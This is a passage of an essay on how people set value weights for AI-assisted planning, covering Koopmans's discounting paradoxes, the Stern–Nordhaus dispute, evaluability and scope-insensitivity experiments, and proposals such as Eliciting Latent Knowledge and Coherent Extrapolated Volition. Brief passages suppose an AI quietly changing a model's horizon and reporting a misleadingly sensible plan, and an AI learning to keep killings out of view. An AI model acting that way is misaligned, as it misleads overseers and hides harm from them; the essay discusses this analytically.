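Any blunting that remains would do more harm on a long list. Suppose ten of the thirty attributes are important and should have 0.8 of the total weight between them, while the other twenty are minor and should have 0.2. If every weight moves a third of the way towards an equal split, the minor attributes end up with about 0.36. No single rating looks badly wrong, since the average minor attribute has only gone from 0.010 to 0.018. But together the twenty attributes the official cares least about now count for nearly twice as much as they should, and the computer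 won't correct this by adding up the weights accurately.

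## Can weights be chosen before anyone knows what they imply?

An official who gives deaths averted a weight of 0.5 may want to change it on learning that it values each life at $33m. Anyone can find that figure with one division, but the consequences of other weights take serious mathematics to work out. People who fix those weights before doing the mathematics may commit themselves to plans they would never have chosen.

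In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), the economist Tjalling Koopmans asked how much a country should save for future generations. He thought the problem "too complicated, or at least too unfamiliar" for anyone to feel comfortable choosing a criterion before seeing where the alternatives led, so he tried several criteria on a simple model of an economy. He argued that people needed the results before they could make the ethical or political choice.

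Koopmans objected to completely separating the choice of an objective from the study of what is feasible. He warned that people who ignore what is feasible may look for a best plan that doesn't exist, or adopt one that turns out to be open to objections they hadn't foreseen.

### A fair principle with no best plan

In Koopmans's model, people produce a single good, which they can either consume or invest. To compare possible futures, a planner adds up welfare over all future time:

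W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt

Here c_t is consumption per person at time t, u converts it into welfare, and ρ is the discount rate. In the additive model's terms, each moment is an attribute and e^(−ρt) is its value weight, apart from scaling. Choosing ρ therefore sets the weights of all future generations at once. Frank Ramsey, who analysed the problem in 1928, thought only equal weights (ρ = 0) were ethically defensible.

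Koopmans found that zero is the smallest discount rate for which this sum has a best path. Even at zero, the sum needs adjusting, because undiscounted welfare can add up to infinity. Koopmans adapted Ramsey's solution, which is to add up how far welfare differs from a benchmark. Koopmans's benchmark was the "golden rule" path, which gives the highest consumption per person that the economy can sustain for ever. Paths that approach it fast enough have a finite total, and all the others are clearly worse.

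But this formula counts welfare per head. A generation of 200 million people gets no more weight than a generation of 100 million with the same living standard, so each of its members counts half as much. To count individuals equally, the planner has to multiply each generation's welfare by its size. If the population starts at 1 and grows at rate n, its size at time t is e^(nt), and the total becomes

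W = ∫ e^(−ρt) e^(nt) u(c_t) dt = ∫ e^(−(ρ−n)t) u(c_t) dt

This is the per-head formula with ρ − n in place of ρ. It has a best path only if ρ is at least n. Counting everyone equally requires ρ = 0, which is too low whenever the population keeps growing. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), Koopmans gave the example of 3% growth a year. The discount rate then has to be at least 3%, and at that rate someone living a century from now counts for a twentieth as much as someone alive today.

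Suppose the economy is on the golden rule path, where capital earns a return equal to population growth, here 3%. Everyone alive gives up $100 and invests it for a century. The fund grows about twentyfold, but so does the population, so each person then receives $100. The sacrifice achieves nothing if gains and losses are compared per head, but it is a large improvement if individuals are counted, because about twenty people gain for each one who lost. Waiting another 23 years would double the number who gain, so by that count it is always better to spend the money later. Yet if nobody ever spends it, nobody gains. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" (quoted in Shiell 2005, *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*).

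Koopmans suggested that an endless future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". Someone could believe that everyone counts equally without suspecting that, in a growing population, this principle might fail to pick out any plan.

### Is the model to blame?

In his published discussion with Koopmans, Fisher made the obvious objection that economists should keep the ethics and change the model. He argued that they had adopted infinite horizons mainly for convenience, because any finite end date is arbitrary, and could drop them if they caused trouble. People would have to moderate their ends if those proved unachievable, but here the analysis itself had broken down, so he wanted to refine it.

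Koopmans answered that a finite horizon raises similar but milder problems. The planner still has to decide how much capital to leave at the end date, and that is a decision about everyone who lives after it. In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans described a planner who keeps ρ at zero and stops the calculation after a century. Consumption is concentrated just before the end, while capital falls to zero or to whatever minimum the planner has set.

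Fisher had a point, since no population can grow for ever. At 3% a year, it would multiply about ten trillion times in a thousand years. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that counting everyone equally is a mistake. But nobody could have traced the problem to the horizon without first working out what the principle implied, and a planner who picks a shorter horizon needs to see its results too. So even if counting everyone equally is right, Koopmans was right that we should work out what weights imply before choosing them.

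Malinvaud and Pasinetti also disagreed about the model. Malinvaud defended its simplicity because it made the difficulties of choosing between generations easy to see. Pasinetti blamed the assumption of one fixed discount rate at every level of consumption. Without it, people could have any preferences, and a rational plan would only have to match those preferences to the interest rate at the margin. On this view, the mathematics constrains a formula without constraining anyone's ethics. That is fair, but an official who sets weights also has to put them into some formula, and usually learns what it rules out by using it.

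Shiell repaired the principle by adding a second one, under which the planner rejects every path on which consumption ever falls. This rules out a splurge, because consumption would have to drop afterwards. Nobody then has a reason to keep saving for one, so a best path exists even though everyone counts equally. Shiell took the original failure as a sign that the formula had left out sustainability, which people value. He found this missing objective by following the existing ones to a conclusion that nobody wanted, whereas the MBA students in Bond and colleagues' experiment found theirs by reading a list.

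Elsewhere in the *Study week* volume, Allais said that studying what an economy can produce before bringing in preferences was useful for theory, but he did not think the procedure was valid for actual planning.

### The same rate in two different worlds

In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans also compared the effects of a discount rate under different conditions. When people can build up capital, a positive rate raises consumption now but leaves distant generations with a permanently lower living standard than they could have had. He called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

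He then imagined that life depended on a resource that people could neither replace nor fully recycle. With ρ = 0, everyone who lives before it runs out gets an equal share. With a positive rate, earlier people consume more and the resource runs out sooner, so some people who would have lived are never born. Someone who settled on a 1% rate while thinking about factories might well reject it in this case.

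Koopmans's view of population weighting also depended on the circumstances. He thought a government ruling two islands should clearly give more weight to the one with more people. He found the argument weaker for successive generations, because policy affects how many people there will be. Weighting by numbers would favour a population more than 5% larger even if everyone in it were 5% worse off. He saw no need for more people if each would be worse off, but still wanted to try the criteria with and without population weighting under various constraints before reaching a considered judgement.

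### Two hundred years from now

Governments use discount rates to decide how much to spend on preventing climate change. A difference of only about one percentage point greatly changes the weight of the distant future. The table shows the weight e^(−ρt) given to welfare 200 years ahead, and the total weight of all later years, expressed in years at today's weight.

| Discount rate on welfare | Weight of welfare in 200 years | Combined weight of all later years |
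|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 819 years |
| 0.5% | 0.37 | 74 years |
| 1.1% | 0.11 | 10 years |
| 1.5% | 0.05 | 3.3 years |

The *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, used a time discount rate of 0.1% a year and called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that these recommendations depended decisively on the near-zero rate and would not hold under different assumptions.

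They were arguing about more than ρ. To compare sums of money at different dates, economists often use the Ramsey rule:

discount rate on money = ρ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Stern's figures were roughly 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. Nordhaus started from the returns people actually earn on investments and arrived at about 4.5%. Preventing $1m of damage 200 years from now is worth about $61,000 today at Stern's rate and about $123 at Nordhaus's.

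Nordhaus also criticized the low rate with an example quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs Stern*. He imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's method, removing it would be worth giving up 15% of the world's consumption today, about $7 trillion. Nordhaus called this absurd. The loss in any one year is tiny, but it never ends, and at a rate of 0.1% the years after the first two centuries together count for 819 times as much as the present one. Someone could think 0.82 a reasonable weight for a year two centuries away without realizing that it would justify such a large sacrifice today.

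However, high rates also have implications that people find hard to accept. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5%, preventing a given loss of welfare today is worth as much as preventing about twenty equal losses 200 years from now.

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting. Asked for the annual rate at which to discount future welfare, they most often answered zero, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%. The median specialist's rate gives welfare 200 years from now more than three times the weight that the mean rate does.

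The experts agreed much more about the discount rate for money. They recommended rates from 0 to 10%, but 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and over three-quarters found 2% acceptable. Many recommended a rate that differed from the one Drupp and colleagues calculated by putting the experts' own figures into the Ramsey rule. This wasn't necessarily inconsistent, since some experts thought the rule left out uncertainty or fairness between generations.

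Experts can also agree on a 2% discount rate while disagreeing about values. Suppose two experts expect growth of 2% a year. One has ρ = 0 and η = 1, and the other has ρ = 1% and η = 0.5, so both recommend 2%. If growth stopped, the first would recommend 0% and value $1m in 200 years at $1m today, while the second would recommend 1% and value it at about $135,000.

### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

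Nordhaus rejected a principle because of a verdict it led to. People who think date of birth shouldn't matter may instead keep the principle and accept the verdict. Philosophers have a general method for handling such conflicts.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that people justify a rule of reasoning by showing that it fits the inferences they accept, and justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, they give up whichever they are less willing to keep. John Rawls applied this idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). On his account, people begin with judgements they make calmly and with some confidence, look for principles that would explain them, and then revise the judgements or the principles until the two fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

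A weight-setter who hears about the wrinkle could raise ρ, decide that $7 trillion is a fair price after all, or add a limit on how much any generation has to sacrifice. The method doesn't favour any of these options, but it requires the weight-setter to know about the conflict, so someone has to work out what the weights imply.

Critics object that the verdicts may be less reliable than the principles. Peter Singer argued in 1974 that many moral judgements come from old customs and discarded religious beliefs, and that a sound principle doesn't have to fit them. People also find it hard to grasp a loss that goes on for ever, so the price in the wrinkle example may seem absurd only because they haven't added up the loss. Enke and colleagues found that uncertain people respond too weakly even to ordinary quantities such as the number of people with a disease.

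Seeing results first also makes it easier to cheat. A government that doesn't want to pay for sea walls can look at the bill and then claim that it values lives less than it had thought. Fixing the weights in advance would prevent this, which is an argument against Koopmans. Officials can get some of the same protection by testing their weights on invented cases, or on another country's coast, before they see how their own plans score. They would still learn what the weights imply, but they would have less reason to fake a change of mind.

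None of this matters much for familiar choices. A family weighing safety against price when it buys a car already has a good idea of what it will end up with. Koopmans's argument applies when people don't know what their weights imply, which is more likely with the work they would hand to a capable AI.

### When only an AI can work out the implications

Some implications of the weights can be worked out without AI. Thirty attributes have 435 trade-off rates, one for each pair, and a spreadsheet can calculate them all from the weights. But officials also need to know which plan would score highest. If an AI designs the flood defences, they have to ask it what the best design would be under their weights, and what the coast would look like after fifty years of decisions made with those weights. If no human can answer those questions, people need AI findings to choose the weights as well as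 to apply them.

A mistake in such a finding can do more damage than a mistake about a single plan. Suppose the AI reports that, with the official's weights, the best defences would cost $4bn. Shocked, the official lowers the weight on deaths averted. But the AI had overlooked a design that saves as many lives for $2bn, which the official would gladly have built. The official has now given up a weight they would have endorsed, and may keep using the lower one for other coasts long after an engineer finds the cheaper design.

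People can check some of these findings. If an AI says that a plan is the best possible under certain weights, another AI or an engineer can disprove it by finding one better plan. A computer can verify a mathematical proof like Koopmans's. A forecast of what fifty years of decisions will do to a coast is much harder to check.

This dependence extends to judgments as well as facts. Fisher and Koopmans accepted the same mathematics but disagreed about whether to change the ethics or the model. An AI that meets such a breakdown might shorten the horizon without telling the officials and report a sensible-looking plan, so they would never learn that there was a choice to make. The AI also has to choose which of a weight's many implications to report, and that choice can influence the person setting the weight.

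Calculating an implication can require value judgements too. In Koopmans's resource model, the best path depends on which level of consumption counts as zero welfare. He set it, "somewhat arbitrarily", at the minimum needed to stay alive. A higher zero point would lead to fewer people, each consuming more, before the resource ran out. An AI running this calculation would have to choose a zero point, and so decide how good a life has to be before adding it improves the world, though the choice might look like a technical setting. Officials who saw only the resulting path and disliked it could change ρ without realising that the zero point had produced it. To avoid this, they would need the AI to list such settings and show the path under several values of each.

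## What happens to weights when outcomes are unfamiliar?

Koopmans's planners could not foresee what a discount rate would do, but they knew what it meant to consume more or less. A capable AI may propose plans whose results people don't know how to judge, even after hearing them described. This could happen for three reasons. People may understand an attribute without knowing how much of it is a lot. The outcome may change the people who have to judge it. Or it may not fit the concepts in which people hold their values, so they can't tell which of their weights apply. Psychologists and economists have measured how people cope with the first problem, unfamiliar scales, but work on the other two is mostly argument.

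### Knowing what a number means but not whether it is good

Suppose the AI adds an attribute to the flood table for how much water comes over the sea wall in a severe storm, in litres per second for each metre of wall. Plan A lets 5 litres over and Plan B lets 2. The officials understand the unit and know that less is better, but they don't know whether 5 litres means wet pavements or flooded houses.

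Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied how people deal with numbers like these. In one experiment, 202 students said what they would pay for CD players. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. The students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but most had little idea whether 0.01% was good. Some saw both players and others saw only one. Hsee also told some students that distortion on most players ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. The table shows the average prices from *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999).

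| What students saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both players, no range | $228 | $204 |
| One player, no range | $212 | $256 |
| Both players, with range | $222 | $186 |
| One player, with range | $222 | $177 |

Students who saw only one of the two players, and didn't know the range of sound quality, would pay more if it was the one that held 20 discs. Hsee's explanation is that they could judge a player's capacity but not its sound. Students who could compare the two players, or knew the range, would pay more for the one with better sound.

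In another experiment, 112 students set salaries for programmers. One candidate had written 70 programs in a computer language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. When each student saw only one candidate, the experienced one was offered $26,800 and the other $32,700. The students knew what a 4.9 average meant at their own university, but not whether 70 programs was a lot.

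Hsee and colleagues also had 294 students rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on a score in an unfamiliar exam. When the students knew only that higher scores were better, the average rating rose from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to just 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3. When they didn't know the range, they rated the applicant much as if they had given the score a weight near zero.

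Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one serving of ice cream valued 7 ounces in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one. A replication with 403 people also found that people valued the lesser option more when they judged the options separately. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at the psychology conference SIPS, reports effects of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations for the three repeated experiments, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. The replication found weaker evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

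The additive model seems well suited to this problem because it requires a worst and a best level for every attribute, but whoever supplies those levels gains some influence over the result. A gap between test scores of 590 and 610 looks larger if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Beattie and Baron in which changing the range affected people's judgements only when the things being judged were unfamiliar. An AI could therefore make 5 litres of water look trivial or alarming by its choice of scale, but it would be harder to do this with deaths.

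People also can't learn from a range how much an attribute matters. The students who knew the range could see that 0.003% was close to the best available, but Hsee didn't tell them whether anyone could hear the difference. They still offered $45 more for the better sound when they saw only one player. Officials might likewise spend hundreds of millions of dollars to get from 5 litres to 2 because 2 is near the best end of the scale. To weigh the attribute sensibly, they need to know how 5 litres affects a street.

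Comparing options side by side does not always lead to better judgements either. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether people judge options reliably either together or separately. Comparison can make a difference look more important than it will feel to someone who experiences only one of the outcomes. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes a 2021 test of this idea in which people imagined selling 80, 160 or 240 copies of a book. People who compared the numbers overestimated how much happier higher sales would make them, relative to people who considered only one number. The catalogue lists the overall replication result as mixed.

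### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Economists often use surveys, a method called contingent valuation, to find out what people would pay for something that nobody sells, such as the survival of wild birds. In the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people in Atlanta shopping malls what they would pay to stop birds from dying in oil ponds. One group's payment would save 2,000 birds, another's 20,000 and the third's 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

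If we divide each average by the number of birds, the price of a bird falls from 4 cents in the first group to about a twentieth of a cent in the third. An analyst who wanted a value weight for birds would get very different figures depending on which group they asked. Critics of contingent valuation concluded that people aren't stating a price for the birds. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, for example, argued that people are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause.

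Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, defends the surveys. He points out that Exxon sponsored the bird study, that respondents filled in the questionnaires on their own, and that many of them were young. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small numbers. He still concedes that the study probably supports the critics, if one accepts evidence from a quick mall survey.

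Schkade and Payne then gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122. A few very large answers raised these figures a lot, and when Carson removed the six largest, the averages fell to $38, $45 and $61. With those answers removed, people seemed willing to pay more for more birds, but only about 60% more for a hundred times as many.

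Carson also counted more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, in answer to critics who had claimed that hardly any existed. He argues that careful surveys usually avoid the problem. People may give similar answers for different amounts because they misunderstand the question, doubt that the larger programme would work, or have a good reason that the researcher overlooked. For example, if buying a habitat would protect five endangered species, people told that their money will protect two of them may reasonably assume it will protect the other three as well.

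In one study that critics often cite, people would pay about $29 to protect a wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57 areas under discussion, which together had about ten times the acreage. Carson takes this as clear evidence that people respond to scale. He also notes that economic theory doesn't specify how much more they should pay, since someone may care less about each additional acre. This is a fair defence of the surveys, but someone setting weights needs to know how much the answers rise with scale, not only that people prefer more to less.

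Hsee's results suggest one reason the answers rise so little. Each group in the bird study saw a single number, and few people know whether 2,000 birds is a lot. Kahneman had argued that earlier researchers missed the effect because they asked the same people about several amounts. That would also fit Hsee's explanation, since people who see several amounts can compare them. But comparison may get only the proportions right, as seems to have happened in the survey of households in Ghana and Kenya.

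### When the outcome changes the judge

Suppose Plan B moves a fishing village inland. Before the move, each family would want $200,000 to accept it. Ten years later, the families have new jobs and friends, their children have grown up in the town, and they would pay $50,000 not to go back. The attribute "families moved" counts against Plan B by their earlier judgement and in its favour by their later one. Asking better questions wouldn't remove the conflict, because both answers could be sincere and well informed.

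In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices can't be made rationally in the usual way, because an experience may teach people something they couldn't have learned without it and may change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. People who have never had a child can't know what it will be like for them, so they can't assign a value to it beforehand. Once they have one, they may judge their lives by different standards. Paul also imagines people who can choose to become vampires. Their friends who have become vampires all love it and would never go back, but those friends now have a vampire's preferences.

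An obvious reply is to rely on testimony. People considering having a child can ask parents, and officials can ask villagers who have moved before. Paul doubts that other people's reports can tell someone what an experience will be like for them in particular. That worry matters less for public decisions, because a minister doesn't have to imagine living inland. Reports from a thousand relocated families may be what the minister needs to predict how the next 300 will fare.

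The vampire example is a harder problem for testimony. If a change makes everyone who goes through it approve of it, their approval is little evidence that the change was good. Asking what caused the approval would help. Villagers who say they feared loneliness and then made friends have learned a fact that their earlier selves would also have found relevant. Their approval would be weaker evidence if they approved only because they had stopped caring about the people and places they lost.

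People can also decide using higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. Someone may want to remain a person who cares about the sea, or may be curious about who they would become. Paul's own proposal, which is close to the second, is that people can choose an experience to discover what it is like and how it will change them, instead of trying to predict whether they will enjoy it. Officials could ask villagers whether they would accept the judgement of their future selves. The villagers' answers would give officials something to weigh before the move, although higher-order preferences can change too.

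There is no testimony to consult about an experience nobody has had. If an AI proposed a drug that permanently removed people's fear of death, officials could ask for a forecast of what users would say, but they would have no users to check it against. They would have to rely on higher-order preferences alone, stated by people who knew very little about the life they were accepting or refusing.

### When the concepts stop fitting

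A person's values depend on how they picture the world. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI trying to help has nothing to make happy. More generally, Wentworth argues that people care about things they infer, such as trees and other people's feelings, and not about the raw data from their senses. To act on someone's values, an AI has to work out what in the real world, if anything, those inferred things correspond to. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

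Many concepts match something in the world clearly enough. Wentworth thinks that even an alien with a very different picture of the world would recognise trees as a repeated pattern, because an observer can learn about one tree by looking at another. Ghosts are at the opposite extreme, since the concept matches nothing in the world. The difficult cases are the concepts in between, which match something but not exactly.

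An AI can face the same difficulty when it improves its own model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Humans went through the same change in physics and still know when a room is warm, so such a crisis need not leave an agent unsure what to do.

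The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a similar problem, model splintering, in which a single concept breaks into several as people or machines adopt a finer model. Some societies treated honour as one clear thing that combined integrity, reputation, rank and chastity. Someone who inherited an instruction from that time to "protect the family's honour" would now have to decide which of these it meant. Splintering has already happened to things people cared about deeply, but any claim about which of today's concepts will splinter next is conjecture.

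The meaning of "deaths averted" could change when outcomes are unfamiliar. Imagine a Plan C that averts 200 deaths, 40 of them by scanning people's brains and running copies on computers after their bodies have drowned. Until now, a survivor's body, memories and experience have all continued together, and the official's $10m was a price for all three. It implies no price for a copy that has the memories but not the body, and may or may not have experiences. Counting the copy as a full life, half a life or nothing would be a new value judgement, even though the attribute would still be called "deaths averted".

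More data about the official's past choices might not help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people choose by applying evaluative concepts, and that a ranking of outcomes leaves out what those concepts mean. Two officials could have made identical decisions about every flood so far, one because they valued people's experiences and the other because they valued the continued life of the body. No one could tell from their records that they would disagree about the copies.

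### Agreement in ordinary cases and divergence in extreme ones

Armstrong, in *Reward splintering for AI design*, describes happiness as a label for a group of features that usually occur together, such as a sense of well-being, genuine smiles and certain chemicals in the brain. In unusual circumstances, these features may not occur together. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, similarly argues that different notions of the good lead to much the same judgments in ordinary life but very different ones in extreme cases. He compares this to grip strength and arm strength, which are closely correlated even though the person with the strongest grip usually isn't the person with the strongest arms.

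Suppose Ana and Ben both want people to be happy. Ana takes "happy" to mean mostly that people feel pleasure (a weight of 0.7) and partly that their wishes are fulfilled (0.3). Ben's weights are reversed, and neither has noticed the difference.

| Outcome | Pleasure | Wishes fulfilled | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor town | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Average town | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
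| Pleasant town | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Permanent euphoria | 100 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Every wish granted, no pleasure | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Ana and Ben rank the three towns in the same order, and their scores never differ by more than 0.4. They could agree on a weight for happiness in a plan for these towns, and it would work well. But when an AI can produce either of the last two outcomes, each thinks the other's favourite is less than half as good as their own. An AI that learned only from their rankings of the towns could have learned either meaning of happiness.

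McClelland's argument about conflicting attributes also applies here, but it concerned decision-makers who knew they had two attributes. Ana and Ben thought they had one, so no sensitivity analysis of its weight would have revealed their disagreement.

Ana and Ben also might not have to choose between the extremes. An outcome with 60 on both attributes, if one is feasible, would score 60 for each of them, far better than any of the towns and not much worse than their favourites.

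The statistics of grip strength are well established, but the extension to ethics rests largely on thought experiments. Alexander's extreme case is a universe in which all matter has become nervous tissue that feels euphoria. Some people consider this the best possible future, and others are horrified by it. Their reactions are evidence that moral views that agree about ordinary kindness can disagree about distant possibilities, though they are weaker evidence of what people would conclude if they faced such a choice and had time to discuss it.

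### Can a good explainer restate anything?

A good enough explainer might avoid all these problems. Irving and Askell's traveller could choose a holiday without learning how passport offices work. An AI that understood both an unfamiliar outcome and people's existing concepts might make every choice as easy by describing how long people would live, whether they would suffer and what they would be free to do, and leaving out the rest.

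De Blanc tested a simple version of such a translation. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand on the one at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. De Blanc's program translates each square s in the new corridor into probabilities φ(t|s) over the squares t in the old one. It picks the probabilities so that, as nearly as possible, either model can predict the effects of moves in the other and both predict the same sights. The value of a new square is then the average value of the old squares it corresponds to:

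U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U_old(t)

The program matches the new right end to the old one almost perfectly, so the agent's goal carries over. But the middle square of the new corridor corresponds to the second and third squares of the old one with a probability of about one half each. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square, the same translation would give the middle square a value of about 0.5. That is too high if the agent wanted to be exactly one step from the left wall, since the middle square is two steps away, and too low if it wanted to get away from the wall without going past the centre. The translation preserves the agent's predictions, but the right value depends on why the agent wanted to stand on the second square.

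Plan C has the same problem. The AI can explain the brain scans in plain words, so the officials know exactly what will happen to the 40 people, but they may still not know whether to count the copies as survivors. Restating an outcome works when people care about the unfamiliar part only because of its familiar effects, as with the passport, but it doesn't settle whether something new is an example of what they already value.

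Even a clear description may leave people unable to judge how good something is. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room in a foreign country costs $50 a night. The traveller knows what $50 is, but not whether it is a good price there. A skilled explainer would add the prices of other hotels, which would probably help. For an outcome with no precedent, there might be no comparable cases to add.

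Judging some outcomes may also require concepts that people don't have. Wentworth doubts that genetic engineering would have fitted into a premodern thinker's picture of the world, and the report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that judging whether an alien form of life matters morally might require concepts humans lack. A teacher could presumably have explained genes to a medieval doctor over several years, but the doctor would then have had a different education and perhaps different values, which brings back Paul's problem. The claim that an AI can explain anything may therefore be true only if the explanation is allowed to change the listener.

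No one knows how often restatement would fail. The argument for it is strong for something like a flood plan, because most of the results would still be familiar ones, such as drowned people and dry houses, however advanced the engineering. The argument is weakest for technologies that alter minds or create new kinds of minds, because these are the most likely to separate things that have always gone together.

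### What a summary has to preserve

An AI that restates a complicated outcome has to leave most of it out. Call the outcome x, its summary s(x), and the value that a well-informed person would give it V(x). The summary is faithful for that person if

s(x) = s(y) implies V(x) = V(y)

A summary is faithful for a person only if they judge any two outcomes with the same summary to be equally good. Suppose two flood plans have the same deaths, cost and wetland loss, but one of them moves 300 families. The three numbers are a faithful summary only for an official who doesn't care about the families. Nobody can tell whether the summary is faithful by checking the numbers, because they are accurate either way.

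To write a faithful summary, then, the AI needs some information about the values that the summary is supposed to help people express. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Unless the AI already treats the genocide as important enough to show, the person won't notice it and will rank that world too high.

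This circularity is less serious than it looks, because summarizing outcomes requires much rougher knowledge of people's values than deciding between them does. An AI doesn't need to know how many dollars a life is worth to know that people would want to hear about a genocide. A summary can also leave out anything too small to change the choice. The AI still has to judge what the officials might care about. When it is unsure, it should include the item, although each addition makes the summary longer and harder to weigh.

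The summary should also separate things that people's concepts have so far combined. "200 deaths averted" is an inaccurate description of Plan C for anyone who might count the copies differently. "160 people survive the flood, and 40 more die but leave copies" at least lets the officials see that they have a decision to make, but the AI would still be saying that the 40 people die, which someone who regards a copy as the same person would reject. A more neutral description would state what happens to the bodies and the memories and let the officials decide whether to call it death.

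Errors in summaries can get worse if developers train an AI on people's reactions to those summaries. In Wentworth's example, some of the pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may infer that people object to seeing mass graves in the news, and learn to prefer worlds where the killings stay hidden. To catch this, developers would have to give some people much fuller accounts of the same worlds and check whether their rankings changed.

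## Can humans postpone the weighing they cannot yet do?

Officials who can't say whether a copy of someone's brain counts as a survivor may not have to decide yet. They could leave the question to people who will understand it better, and meanwhile avoid doing anything those people would regret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. An AI built this way would have a description of whose judgement to follow and how they should reach it, instead of a table of weights.

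### A chain of trusted judges

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe one version. Most of their report is about getting an AI to say honestly what it knows, such as whether a security camera shows the real room or a faked picture. That problem is unsolved. If it were solved, people could ask the AI questions they understand about any possible future and trust its answers. They still couldn't just ask how good a plan would be in the long run, because the answer might depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

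Christiano and colleagues therefore have people judge only the next 24 hours. The procedure goes like this:

1. The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a different tomorrow. Most of these contain someone whom today's person might trust with the next judgement, usually the same person a day older.
2. Today's person compares the candidates by asking the AI what happened to them. If one had dinner and another missed a meal, the first is probably the better choice.
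3. The chosen successor picks the next one in the same way, and this repeats many times.
4. The last person in the chain has had time to learn what matters for the distant future. The AI takes whichever action this person would like best.

Call today's person H₀ and the last one H_n. Each H_t chooses H_(t+1), and the AI then picks

a* = the action a that maximises U_n(a)

where U_n(a) is how much H_n likes the results of a. Today's person never has to work out U_n, only to choose H₁.

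The AI acts on predictions of these choices instead of waiting years for people to make them. Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict the opinions of distant successors in any detail, but they think it doesn't need to, because those people will be unhappy if they turn out to be powerless, whatever they want. So the AI keeps people safe, gathers resources and influence that could serve many purposes, and uses them once people have worked out what they want.

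For the flood official, this would be much easier than giving a copied brain a weight. The official might have to choose between a week of talking to neurologists, philosophers and the families involved, and a week of watching advertisements from the company that makes the scanner. Most people could tell which week would leave them better able to judge. The official could also get help, for example by having two AI systems debate which successor to trust, or could choose a wiser person, or even a machine, as the successor.

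The scheme makes the large assumption that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy, even while their AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence. It also assumes that people will accept AI systems that mostly wait for instructions and provide only the basics, as today's moral views define them, and that everyone in the chain is basically reasonable. These are large assumptions too. Christiano and colleagues offer the scheme as an illustration, not a finished design, and leave several problems open, such as how to combine the views of many possible successors when nobody knows which one will exist.

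### Predicting what people would want

An older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), skips the chain and suggests that an advanced AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI should act only where these improved wishes agree. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would do what he asked without giving him what he wants.

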